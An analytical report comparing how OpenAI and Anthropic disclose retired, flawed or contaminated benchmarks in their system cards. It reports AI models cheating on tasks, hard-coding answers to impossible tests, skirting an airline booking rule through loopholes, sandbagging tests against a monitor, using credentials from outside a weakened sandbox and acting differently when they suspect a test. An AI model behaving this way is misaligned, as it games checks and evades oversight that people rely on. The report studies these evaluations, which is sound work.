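A retired test can stay in use for another purpose. OpenAI gave Astra tasks from Monorepo-Bench to see whether it could deliberately underperform without a monitoring system noticing. Nearly saturated tasks suit this purpose because a deliberate failure stands out when the model would normally succeed. More than four months after OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it was still using the benchmark's tasks to test whether models can control the form of their written reasoning, for example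 by keeping it in lowercase. An unfair coding grader doesn't affect this test, because the result doesn't depend on whether the code is correct.

### Warnings before retirement

In September OpenAI said it was considering retiring two biology tests that it used as signs of the High level. One has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and the other, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had noticed in July that its new models scored lower than GPT-5.5 on both. It suggested then, and again in September, that the tests might be saturated and the drops might be noise.

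Advance notice lets readers discount a score while the series continues. But a small drop is weak evidence of saturation. On a 60-question test, a score of about 84% has a standard error of nearly five points, so two equally capable models can easily differ by that much whether or not their scores are near the maximum. Other evidence suggests that the multiple-choice set is saturated. Terra scored 84.1% and Astra 90.00% when OpenAI counted refused questions as correct.

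On TroubleshootingBench, Sol scored 48.0% and Astra 48.44% before any adjustment for refusals. A test can be saturated at that level only if a large share of its questions are defective or ungradable, and OpenAI does not report finding this.

Scores were just as flat on ProtocolQA, a similar test based on published procedures, where Sol scored 43.5% and Astra 41.36%, but OpenAI expressed no doubt about that test. The models exceed the indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench (36.4%) but not the one on ProtocolQA (54%). OpenAI may therefore be calling TroubleshootingBench "saturated" because models have passed its threshold. That would be a sensible reason to retire the test, but it doesn't mean the best models have reached the highest achievable score. OpenAI also has more reason to look for a hidden ceiling on ProtocolQA scores, because a ceiling below the threshold would make every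 model look safe.

### The section on retired evaluations

The most detailed notice is a section of the Astra card headed "Retiring Evaluations", which covers two biology tests that OpenAI had used to judge whether a model was near the Critical level. For each test, OpenAI describes the design, gives a last score and explains what was wrong. OpenAI also says it was already working on replacements before it began testing Astra. If so, Astra's results did not prompt the decision to retire the tests, though in July OpenAI had not called them temporary.

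By reading transcripts of the models' work on the protein-binding test, OpenAI found that the variable name "single_true" had revealed to some interim versions that exactly one of the five candidates would bind. With that information, a model could pick a candidate at random and be correct 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of the indicative threshold of 30%.

Astra and a version of it trained not to refuse both scored 0.0%, while Sol had scored 7.6%. Picking a single candidate at random would score higher than any of them. The models may often have named several candidates, or none, but OpenAI doesn't discuss this. The unexplained zeros are a reason to suspect that the test has a problem besides the leak.

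The second test compared DNA sequences designed by the model with those from Ledidi, a freely available design program, and used BPNet's predictions to judge which were better. Astra won 11.27% of the comparisons and Sol 13.7%, far below the 90% threshold. OpenAI's worry that models will mimic BPNet's mistakes is a sound reason to expect misleading gains in future, but it doesn't explain Astra's low score.

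Even this notice in the Astra card omits an earlier change to the thresholds. OpenAI writes that it used thresholds of 30% and 90% "in the past", but in April it had set them at 50% for protein binding and 80% for DNA design. It changed both in July, citing a survey of 20 experts, without mentioning the earlier figures. The change did not alter any result, because no model came close to either set of thresholds.

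A shorter notice in the April card is a better example in one respect, because OpenAI named the faults in two parts of a test suite it had stopped using and said that each would stay out of use until it had an improved version. The suite tests whether a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. In Anti-scheming, a general-purpose monitor did not match a grader written for the specific task. In Memory, the grading of answers was unreliable. The main text of the two later cards doesn't mention either part returning.

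### Scores published with a warning

OpenAI has kept HealthBench, its general medical benchmark, but has warned since July that scores are approaching a noise ceiling. Scores over a longer period are stronger evidence for this than the narrow spread among recent models. Adjusted for answer length, GPT-5 scored 57.7 and Astra, more than a year later, scored 58.3. Over the same period, scores on HealthBench Professional rose from 46.2 to 64.7. OpenAI also says that gains on the Professional version have been much better at predicting gains on other internal tests, but it hasn't published those tests or an estimate of where the ceiling lies. Another variant, HealthBench Consensus, looks even closer to its limit, with scores of 95.6 for GPT-5 and 95.5 for Astra, but OpenAI doesn't give a separate warning about it.

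The warning on Astra's 100% in ExploitBench is more specific, since OpenAI backs it with the case in which Astra recalled a different flaw. Besides contamination, a change that OpenAI had made to the scoring since July may also have raised the score. A task now earns full credit if any of five attempts reaches the final stage, whereas the old rule counted only the individual steps that the model had demonstrated. OpenAI discloses the change and says that it raises scores slightly. ExploitGym has a stricter rule, under which a second AI agent must confirm that the model used the intended flaw, so the solution that Astra remembered would not have counted under that rule.

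In the April card, OpenAI flags a score that was too low. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI starred the figure and explained in a note that the result came from requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. This means the test counted acceptable answers as violations.

OpenAI left the faulty figure in place and did not calculate a corrected one. It also didn't say whether the same requests had lowered the older models' scores in the table. The extremism score in that table fell by the same amount, from 1.000 to 0.925, without a star or an explanation of its own. OpenAI wrote only that "most" of the declines were not statistically significant. In July, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one category because they overlapped. It announced the merger, but there is no later score for hate alone to check the explanation against.

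Sometimes the warning comes from an outside tester. METR tried to estimate how long a software task Sol could complete on its own, measured by the time a person would need, but detected so much cheating that it did not consider the estimate robust. OpenAI included METR's objection in the GPT-5.6 card but left out the estimate. This prevents anyone from quoting the number without the warning, but readers have to go to METR's own report to find the estimate.

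### Revised tests

A developer that revises a test can preserve comparisons by rescoring older models. When OpenAI began adjusting HealthBench scores for answer length in April, it rescored four older models and published the adjusted and unadjusted figures side by side. Of the five models in the table, GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted score (64.2), the lowest adjusted score (50.9), and by far the longest answers, averaging 4,222 characters.

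Scores on MLE-Bench Revised can't be compared directly with earlier MLE-Bench results. In April, the test consisted of 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and a model succeeded if it did well enough against human competitors to earn a bronze medal. In the revised version, which first appeared in July, OpenAI lets the model see its score on the hidden data up to three times while it works. OpenAI then ranks the result against strong machine-made solutions that it generated beforehand with extra computation. OpenAI says the revised version gives more information than the original but is closer to saturation, so it may not stay useful for long.

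For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI scored SEC-bench Pro with the public grader, which is weaker than the improved version it now uses. The improved grader includes an agent that reviews how the model reached its result and checks whether the flaw the model found is in the expected part of the program. OpenAI reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer, which gives other developers the chance to adopt it. Until they do, their SEC-bench Pro scores and OpenAI's come from different graders. OpenAI also moved to a newer version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline throughout each run, and it removed the two-hour and six-hour limits that had applied in July.

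OpenAI made some smaller changes without comment. A virology test had 350 questions in April and July but 322 in September. OpenAI described the 54% threshold for ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score in April and as the 80th percentile of expert scores in July. A test of whether models can predict if a viral shell will assemble properly used 1,000 held-out examples in July and 1,100 in September, when its software environment no longer had graphics processors. Astra scored 0.528 on that test, almost the same as Sol's 0.529, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested Sol on the changed version.

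### From the GPT-5.5 card to the Astra card

This table traces the tests listed in the GPT-5.5 card through the next two cards. It excludes tests of the safeguards around the model, such as misuse filters. "No notice" means the card's main text neither includes the test nor mentions its removal, though an appendix may still cover it.

| Test in the GPT-5.5 card (April) | GPT-5.6 card (July) | Astra card (September) |
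|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Revised: hate and harassment merged, violence renamed gore | Kept |
| Disallowed content in ChatGPT traffic | Revised method | No notice |
| Image inputs | Kept | Kept |
| Accidental destruction of data | Kept | No notice; a new workplace test covers similar behaviour |
| User confirmations during computer use | Kept | No notice; the same workplace test covers similar behaviour |
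| Jailbreaks | Kept, with a warning that results are "directional" | Kept; fixed set of prompts added |
| Prompt injection (Connectors) | Kept | Retired: saturated |
| HealthBench, including Professional | Kept; HealthBench flagged as near a noise ceiling | Kept with the same warning |
| Mental health conversations | Kept | Kept |
| Factual errors flagged by users | Kept; one measure replaced without notice | Kept |
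| Deception in ChatGPT traffic | Revised method | No notice |
| Misaligned behaviour in internal coding work | Revised method | Revised: more categories |
| Monitor's ability to detect misaligned behaviour | No notice | One part back in revised form |
| Monitorability of written reasoning | Revised: three parts added | Kept |
| Control over written reasoning | Kept; one instruction type left out | Kept; results from three of five datasets |
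| First-person fairness | Kept | No notice |
| Virology troubleshooting | Kept; new threshold | Kept; fewer questions, no reason given |
| ProtocolQA | Kept | Kept |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | Flagged as possibly saturated | Flagged for possible retirement |
| TroubleshootingBench | Flagged as possibly saturated | Flagged for possible retirement |
| Biochemistry gains over the previous model | No notice | Absent |
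| Protein binding | Kept; threshold changed | Retired: limitations including the leaked number; last score given |
| DNA design | Kept; threshold changed | Retired: graded by predictions; last score given |
| SecureBio's biology tests | Kept | Kept |
| US government tests (biology and cybersecurity) | No notice | Absent |
| Capture the Flag | Revised: harder set | Retired: saturated |
| CVE-Bench | Kept | Retired: saturated |
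| Cyber Range | No notice | Absent |
| VulnLMP | Kept | Retired: replaced |
| Irregular's cybersecurity tests | Kept; new suite added | Kept |
| UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests | Kept | No notice |
| Monorepo-Bench | Retired: becoming saturated | Reason repeated |
| MLE-Bench | Revised as MLE-Bench Revised | Kept |
| Internal research debugging | Kept | Kept |
| OPQA | Retired: some problems unsolvable | Reason repeated |
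| Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests | Kept | Kept |

Of the 36 entries, 19 survive in some form in the Astra card. OpenAI gave a reason for retiring eight of the others, and the remaining nine disappeared without a notice. The tests under its Preparedness Framework are listed in the table from virology troubleshooting onwards. OpenAI gave a reason for seven of the 11 that disappeared from this group, but for only one of the six other missing tests. The difference may be because the framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing for dangerous capabilities.

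Some of the unexplained removals have likely reasons. GPT-5.5 had passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in Cyber Range, a set of simulated network attacks, so the test had little room to measure further improvement. The new workplace test in the Astra card measures destructive actions and the effect of asking users for confirmation, which makes the two older tests partly redundant. Outside testers may have lacked time or access, or may have published their results elsewhere.

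The loss of the first-person fairness test is harder to explain. It used more than 600 prompts to check whether a model's answers contained more harmful stereotypes when the user's name suggested one gender rather than the other. It was the only test in the bias chapter of the April and July cards, and the main text of the Astra card has no bias chapter.

For the two tests based on ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI took real conversations, had a new model write the last reply, and used the results to forecast how often that model would misbehave after release. In July, OpenAI said it had changed the method too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, and that it would make such checks a priority for future cards. The main text of the Astra card contains no check of the July forecasts for Sol and no new forecast for ChatGPT. Its only simulation of this kind uses coding work by OpenAI's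 own employees.

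## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose weak tests

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026) have no counterpart to OpenAI's "Retiring Evaluations" section. Anthropic instead comments on weak tests beside the scores, in footnotes, or in its account of the release decision. These cards don't show how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI disclose weak tests.

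### Cyber benchmarks that stopped measuring progress

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 states that the model had saturated all of the company's current cybersecurity tests. Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of public Capture the Flag challenges, and 66% of CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

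The Cybench figure depends on a generous counting rule. Anthropic gave the model 30 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Under this rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 96% chance of solving the challenge. The rule suits a safety test, since a real attacker can also keep trying, but it makes scores approach the maximum quickly. The success rate per attempt might have stayed informative for longer.

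The CyberGym result is harder to call "saturated", because Opus 4.6 failed a third of the tasks with one attempt at each. Anthropic's better argument was that the model showed skills in staff testing that the benchmarks did not capture, including some the company had expected to see only later. A benchmark can miss skills whatever the model's score. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal threshold for cyber capability, so no required safeguard depended on these results. The company promised harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

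Anthropic announced in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that it had dropped CyberGym because the best models could now score at or near the maximum. It gave no CyberGym score with the announcement, so readers can't see how far models had climbed from 66%. The card also has no section on Cybench or the five sets of custom challenges that Anthropic had used in February, and the introduction to the cyber chapter doesn't mention them. Anthropic may have explained the change in the card for one of the several other models it released between February and July, including Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

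Anthropic did explain how one of the new tests, ExploitGym, differs from CyberGym. In ExploitGym, the model receives a known vulnerability and must turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. The test's 869 vulnerabilities come from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Researchers at UC Berkeley built it with collaborators from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several universities.

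Three of the other cyber tests in the Opus 5 card award partial credit, which can reveal differences that a single pass mark would hide. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal test, the model must find a flaw in open-source software without hints and develop it into an attack. Grades run from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for control over what the program executes. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, so a test that counted only crashes would have rated them about equal. But Mythos 5 earned the top grade on 13 targets and Opus 5 on four. The pattern was similar on a set of flaws in Firefox 147. Both models made at least partial progress in about nine out of ten attempts, but Mythos 5 completed the attack in 88.4% and Opus 5 in 52.4%.

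The new tests also have weaknesses. Anthropic disclosed that in ExploitGym, the model under test always judges whether its own successful attacks used the intended vulnerability. A model that misunderstands its attack may therefore misjudge it, and differences in judging may explain part of the gap between two models' scores. On ExploitBench, Anthropic raised the time limit from five hours to 12. It also counted complete attacks from a second set of runs, in which the software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. OpenAI scored the same 41 flaws by a different rule, so the two companies' results aren't comparable.

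Anthropic's section on ExploitBench has no contamination warning. About six weeks later, OpenAI published its evidence that a model had recalled a flaw from training, so Anthropic may not have known of the problem in July. Anthropic was still using the benchmark in September, when it listed ExploitBench among the tests on which Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card.

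For Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, Anthropic highlighted CVE Rediscovery, an internal test built from 1,829 published vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Anthropic qualified this result in a footnote, reported in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), which said that Mythos 5.2 was roughly on par with Opus 5.5 at finding vulnerabilities on the company's other evaluations.

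The highlighted result was therefore more favourable than the rest of the evidence. Because the vulnerabilities were already public, memorisation could also have raised the score, unless Anthropic used only those disclosed after the models' training data ended. Some outside evidence does support an improvement. An engineer at Mozilla, which develops Firefox, said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1 in its scans.

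### The airline-booking case

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes a test that penalised the model for a solution the test's designers had not foreseen. The test belongs to τ²-bench, a Sierra benchmark in which a model serves simulated customers while following a business's rules. In the airline section, one rule forbids changes to basic economy bookings, so the grader counts a refusal as correct when a customer asks for a change.

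Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule. It could cancel the booking and make a new one for the dates the customer wanted, which it reasoned was not a modification. Or it could upgrade the customer to a higher cabin, which the rules allowed even for basic economy, and then change the flight, as the rules allowed for that cabin. It could also move the customer back down afterwards. The model's written reasoning mentioned customers' distress, for example after a death in the family. The grader marked these answers as failures.

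Anthropic described the episode more favourably in its launch post than in the card. In the launch-post passage quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), it presented the upgrade route as a sign that its model had outgrown some benchmarks and called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". In the card, Anthropic also praised the model's helpfulness but wrote that the behaviour conflicted with the apparent intent of the rules. It pointed readers to its tests for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a scoring rule without doing the intended work, and advised businesses to write their policies precisely. When Anthropic reworded the rule to explicitly ban every route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

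Whether the grader was wrong depends on the purpose of the airline's rule. If the airline wanted to charge for flexibility, a customer who paid for an upgrade met that aim. If it wanted cheap bookings to stay fixed, the model got around the rule, most obviously when it moved the customer back down. The written policy doesn't settle the question, so the score on these tasks is a poor measure of whether a model follows policy. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion and recommended against using the airline section to compare models or measure adherence to policy.

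Anthropic still published the original scores, next to those from a version it had corrected:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

The loopholes can't account for all of the gain, because Anthropic also fixed other faults in the set-up and grading. The corrections also changed the ranking. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original test, but on the corrected one Opus 4.5 led by ten points and Opus 4.1 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5. A developer that repairs a test after its new model loses points has an interest in the result. Anthropic reduced this concern by running two older models on both versions and submitting its fixes to the benchmark's authors, so that others could inspect them. It was less careful with the original figure, which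 the card gives as 70.1% in the main table and 67.9% in a footnote elsewhere.

Three months later, Anthropic left the airline results out of the Opus 4.6 card, explaining that the benchmark's developers had not yet addressed the loopholes. It could have continued the series with its corrected version, which already had scores for three models. It reported the telecom section, where Opus 4.6 scored 99.25% and the four other models in the table scored at least 98.0%. Anthropic didn't describe that section as saturated, though it fits the definition better than CyberGym did at 66%.

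### Memorised answers

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic described how it tries to keep test answers out of training data. It removed documents containing five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer tasks, it dropped any training document that shared more than 40% of its overlapping 20-token runs with an evaluation. It also removed documents carrying a canary string, an arbitrary sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers add so that developers can recognise and exclude the text. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for benchmark fragments.

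The filters missed some material from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. In one problem, Opus 4.5 had to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, write it as a fraction in lowest terms, and add the numerator and denominator. The model's method was sound until it subtracted the empty set a second time, which gave it 27,903/32,768. Those numbers add up to 60,671, but the model wrote that they add up to 237, the correct answer.

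This is strong evidence that the model remembered the answer, since its own working led to a different one. Anthropic investigated and found that the training data contained rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models. Filters that look for matching text tend to miss paraphrases. Anthropic asked other researchers to add canary strings to public tests and to models' answers.

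Anthropic continued to report AIME 2025, but warned beside Opus 4.6's score of 99.79% that contamination may have inflated it. The warning includes no estimate of the inflation, and a score that high leaves almost no room to measure improvement.

The methods in the Opus 4.5 card are also poorly suited to SWE-bench Verified. Its solutions are in the public history of ordinary software projects, where a fix need not resemble a test document or carry a canary string. Anthropic named Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, as a benchmark with low contamination, but its section on contamination reports no finding for SWE-bench. OpenAI's probe, which included Opus 4.5, therefore gave more direct evidence on that benchmark, though its Claude example was weak.

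By July, Anthropic was relying more on tests that appeared after a model's training data ended. Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026. Anthropic tested it on problems from the June 2026 release of ArXivMath, which draws on newly published mathematics papers, and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, held on July 15 and 16. Fresh questions prevent this kind of memorisation, but models can still saturate them. Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each of the six Olympiad problems, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts checked one solution per problem and gave each full marks.

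### SWE-bench after OpenAI withdrew its support

Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI asked developers to stop in February 2026. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled scores from Anthropic's system cards: 88.6% for Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Mythos 5. It lists no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Because OpenAI retired the test and Anthropic kept it, customers can no longer use it to compare the two companies' models.

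Anthropic published a SWE-bench Pro score of 52.0% for Opus 4.5, reported only the Verified and Multilingual versions of SWE-bench in the Opus 4.6 card, and then reported Pro again for Mythos Preview, with a score of 77.8%. OpenAI had recommended Pro before Anthropic returned to it, but that may not be why Anthropic did so.

OpenAI retracted that recommendation on July 8. In the Opus 5 card, published 16 days later, Anthropic reported 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro. The section on the two benchmarks doesn't mention either of OpenAI's audits. It still describes the SWE-bench Verified tasks as ones that engineers confirmed were solvable, and it presents SWE-bench Pro as a harder test with less leakage of public solutions.

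Anthropic left SWE-bench Verified out of its summary table without explanation, perhaps because a score of 96% leaves little to compare. But SWE-bench Pro is in the table's first row, with Opus 5 at 79.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6. A reader unaware of the July audit would take this as one of the card's main results. Opus 5's near-perfect score on Dan and colleagues' repaired version suggests that flaws in the original test caused many of its failures there, although the two scores can't be compared directly because the harness and the set of tasks also changed.

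Sixteen days may have been too short to reconsider a benchmark, but adding a sentence of warning would have taken little time. Continuing to publish the scores is defensible in itself, because it allows comparison with older Claude models. Anthropic also reported alternatives in the same chapter, including DeepSWE, whose tasks people wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. Opus 5 scored 68.8% on DeepSWE, behind Sol's 72.7%, although it was ahead of Sol on SWE-bench Pro.

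### Faults noted beside the score

For many smaller faults, Anthropic changes how it runs a test and describes the change next to the result. The most transparent example is ProgramBench, which gives a model a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to rebuild the source code. Hidden tests then compare the two programs' behaviour. Anthropic ran those tests on the original programs and excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original passed fewer than 90% of its tests. On the remaining tasks, it ignored any test that the original failed.

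This rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on how well a Claude model performs. Anthropic also published scores for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 for comparison, although results on the reduced set can't be compared with anyone else's results on all 200 tasks. Its note on RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level mathematics problems, is less useful. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that it had corrected "minor issues" in the reference answers and grading, but not how many problems this affected, even though each problem is worth four percentage points.

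Some faults come from the computers that run the test. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, limits on memory and other resources made up to 13% of results unreliable. An effect that large could easily exceed the difference between two competing models. Anthropic doubled the limits for every model it tested, which cut these errors to below 1%.

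Anthropic sometimes reports the less favourable figure. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark made by Cognition, Opus 5 did worse at its highest effort settings because it made extra edits that the grader penalised. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss. It explained this in the system card but reported the scores it got without the instruction.

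The Opus 4.6 card contains a more fundamental warning about Anthropic's testing process. Under time pressure, staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own assessment. It judged the risk small, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous misalignment in the model. That argument is somewhat circular if the finding came from software the model had helped to repair. Anthropic's other argument, that its current training methods are unlikely to produce such a model, isn't circular in this way.

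### Tests that left the cards

The tables of contents in Anthropic's system cards provide a shorter record of capability tests than those in OpenAI's. The five cards before Opus 4.5's, including those for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, had no dedicated capabilities section, and Anthropic published most of those results in its launch posts. A benchmark's absence from those cards therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had dropped it.

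The table tracks selected tests across three later cards. "No section" means the test has no heading in the card's contents list. It doesn't rule out a mention elsewhere in the card or an explanation in another model's card.

| Test | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Reported | Called saturated | No section |
| CyberGym | Reported | Called saturated | Retired: saturated |
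| Custom cyber challenges | Reported | Called saturated | No section |
| τ²-bench, airline | Reported with a corrected version and a warning | Omitted: loopholes not fixed | No section |
| τ²-bench, retail and telecom | Reported | Reported | No section |
| AIME 2025 | Reported; memorised answer disclosed | Reported with a contamination warning | No section; 2026 Olympiad reported |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Reported | Reported | No section |
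| SWE-bench Verified | Reported | Reported | Reported, but not in the summary table |
| SWE-bench Pro | Reported | No section | Reported |
| Terminal-Bench | Version 2.0 | Version 2.0 | Replaced by FrontierBench |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Original version | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 |

Saturation probably explains several of the changes Anthropic did not explain in these cards. Opus 4.6 scored 91.31% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below GPT-5.2's 93.2%. According to R&D World, Mythos 5 had reached 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by June. Anthropic described FrontierBench as a successor with harder tasks from the same team, and Opus 5 scored between 43% and 45% on it, depending on who ran the test.

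The clearest retirement notice in the three cards concerns a set of AI research tasks that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous autonomy. Opus 4.6 passed the thresholds on most of them. In one task, it sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of 34, and the threshold was a factor of 4. Anthropic wrote that the tests were saturated or nearly so, that they were no longer useful for ruling out the capability, and that it was discontinuing them. It published a last set of results with the thresholds and charts that included earlier models.

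Even here, "saturated" mainly means that the model had passed the threshold. On the harder part of one task, writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, Opus 4.6 passed 65.83% of the tests, below the required 90%. Anthropic's summary overlooked this result and named time-series forecasting as the only task on which the model fell short. Readers could notice the discrepancy because Anthropic had published the details.

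Anthropic also introduced harder tests of harmful requests with Opus 4.6 because the older ones were nearing saturation. The Opus 5 card no longer has separate headings for these tests or for those that put requests in an ambiguous context. Anthropic may have merged both sets into its standard tests. Both cards have sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, political even-handedness and prompt injection.

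The biology chapter also became shorter. In February, it included uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. The July headings list only automated tests. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it may skip expensive studies such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It regarded Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so it probably skipped the missing trials under this policy rather than retiring them.

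In November, Anthropic repeated an exercise with biology experts for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what kind of result would have crossed it. This makes weak tests harder to spot, because readers can't tell when a test is about to stop being useful for ruling out that a model has crossed the threshold.

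For tests of conduct, the main weakness Anthropic disclosed in November was evaluation awareness. It ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine a model's actions, which it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models acting more cautiously when they suspect a test, and the percentages don't measure how much.

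### Comparing the developers

The table compares OpenAI's notices with Anthropic's. It leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but that isn't evidence that their system cards lack such notices or that the companies conceal flawed tests.

| Developer | Is a reason given? | Are last results given? | Is a successor named? | Can old and new scores be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usually for dangerous-capability tests, often only "saturated"; seldom for other missing tests | For two retired biology tests, but not for the four tests dropped as saturated in September 2026 | Often, as with GPT-Red's attacks and the benchmarks that replaced VulnLMP | Rarely; OpenAI rescored older models on HealthBench, but MLE-Bench Revised starts a new series |
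| Anthropic | Yes for CyberGym, the airline test and the AI research tasks; no reason beside the missing SWE-bench Verified row | Yes for the AI research tasks; no new CyberGym score with its retirement notice | Yes for CyberGym and Terminal-Bench | Partly; Anthropic ran several recent models on the new cyber tests, but its published comparisons leave out Opus 4.6 |

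## Corrections to scores already published

A score can change after publication even when the developer keeps the test. The developer may find an error in its own work, catch the model cheating, or replace a number on a web page. Anthropic and OpenAI list many of these changes in a changelog, a dated record at the front of a system card. They also publish scores in launch posts, the web pages that announce new models. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra has no changelog.

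### Errors in the original figures

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported results on a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Each programming task is essentially impossible to solve because of a hidden obstacle, such as a bug in the tests or a missing component. A model can report the problem, or it can cheat, for example by writing code that returns the expected answer only for the faulty test. An automated classifier measured how often the models cheated, first when given only the request and then with a prompt that asked them to report unreasonable tasks and not to hard-code test cases.

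Anthropic first reported that, with the longer prompt, Opus 4 cheated in 5% of cases and Sonnet 4 in 10%. On September 2, 2025, it corrected these rates to 19% and 7%. The correction reversed the models' order, with Sonnet 4 now shown to follow the instruction better than Opus 4.

A footnote gives the old and new rates, so readers can see how large the error was, but it doesn't explain how the error arose. Anthropic had already published the correct rates on August 5, in an addendum about Claude Opus 4.1. For the next four weeks, the older document still gave the wrong rates, with no warning.

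The caption under the corrected table still describes the old results. Anthropic says there that Opus 4 did best with the longer prompt and may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4, and that the prompt cut cheating by a factor of more than 9 for Opus 4 and 4.5 for Sonnet 4. Both models cheated in 51% of cases without the prompt, so the correct factors are about 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic's broader finding still holds, since the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated in 80% of cases even with the prompt.

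In November 2025, Anthropic corrected a more serious mistake in the Opus 4.5 card. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, some public and some restricted. Anthropic's chart had shown scores on the public test puzzles, and the card had stated that the company trained only on the public training puzzles. Anthropic had actually shuffled the two public sets together and trained on a new split of the combined set, so the test used for the chart was probably contaminated.

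Anthropic replaced the chart with the foundation's own results on semi-private puzzles, which had not been in the training data. It explained both mistakes in the changelog but didn't list the old or new scores. Readers of the revised card can't tell how much the public scores overstated the model's ability. That difference would have been useful evidence about the effect of contamination.

Some corrections change how a score is described but not the score itself. Two days after publishing its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker Claude model, so readers need the correct name to know whether those safeguards could have affected a score. Anthropic also corrected the effort setting for Fable's best result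 on Vending-Bench from "max" to "high". It listed these changes in the same entry as a switch to American spelling, so readers have to pick out the ones that matter.

### Answers that models found online

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that a model has to answer by searching the web. If someone posts the questions and answers online, the model may find the posted answer instead of the evidence for it. This happens during the test, so removing the answers from the training data doesn't prevent it.

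The Opus 4.6 card describes Anthropic's defences against the same problem on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions, when the model has web access. A blocklist stops the search tools from reaching certain pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads every transcript and flags those in which the model may have found an answer on a page about the benchmark. Staff check the flagged transcripts and mark the answer wrong in confirmed cases. The blocklist covers only pages that someone has already identified, and the reviewing model can miss a leak.

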